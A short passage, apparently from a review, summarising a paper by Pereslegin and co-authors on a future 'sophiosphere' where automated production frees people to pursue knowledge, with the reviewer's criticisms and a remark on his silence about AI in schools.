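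They have an idea of what people might do instead of working. In their view, societies so far have been organised around fear, first of violence and then of hunger. In a later form of civilisation, which they call the *sophiosphere*, production would be largely automatic and people would live mainly to gain knowledge, out of curiosity. They expect this change to take thousands of years, so it doesn't help a lawyer or a young scientist today. They also don't explain how curiosity would sustain people if machines made most of the discoveries, though people still enjoy chess even though computers play it better.

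The paper lists education as one of the four basic processes of any society, along with gaining knowledge, government and production, and the authors expect it to be the last to decline as the present crisis deepens. Pereslegin has made no known statements since the release of ChatGPT about AI in schools or AI's effect on people's habits of thought.
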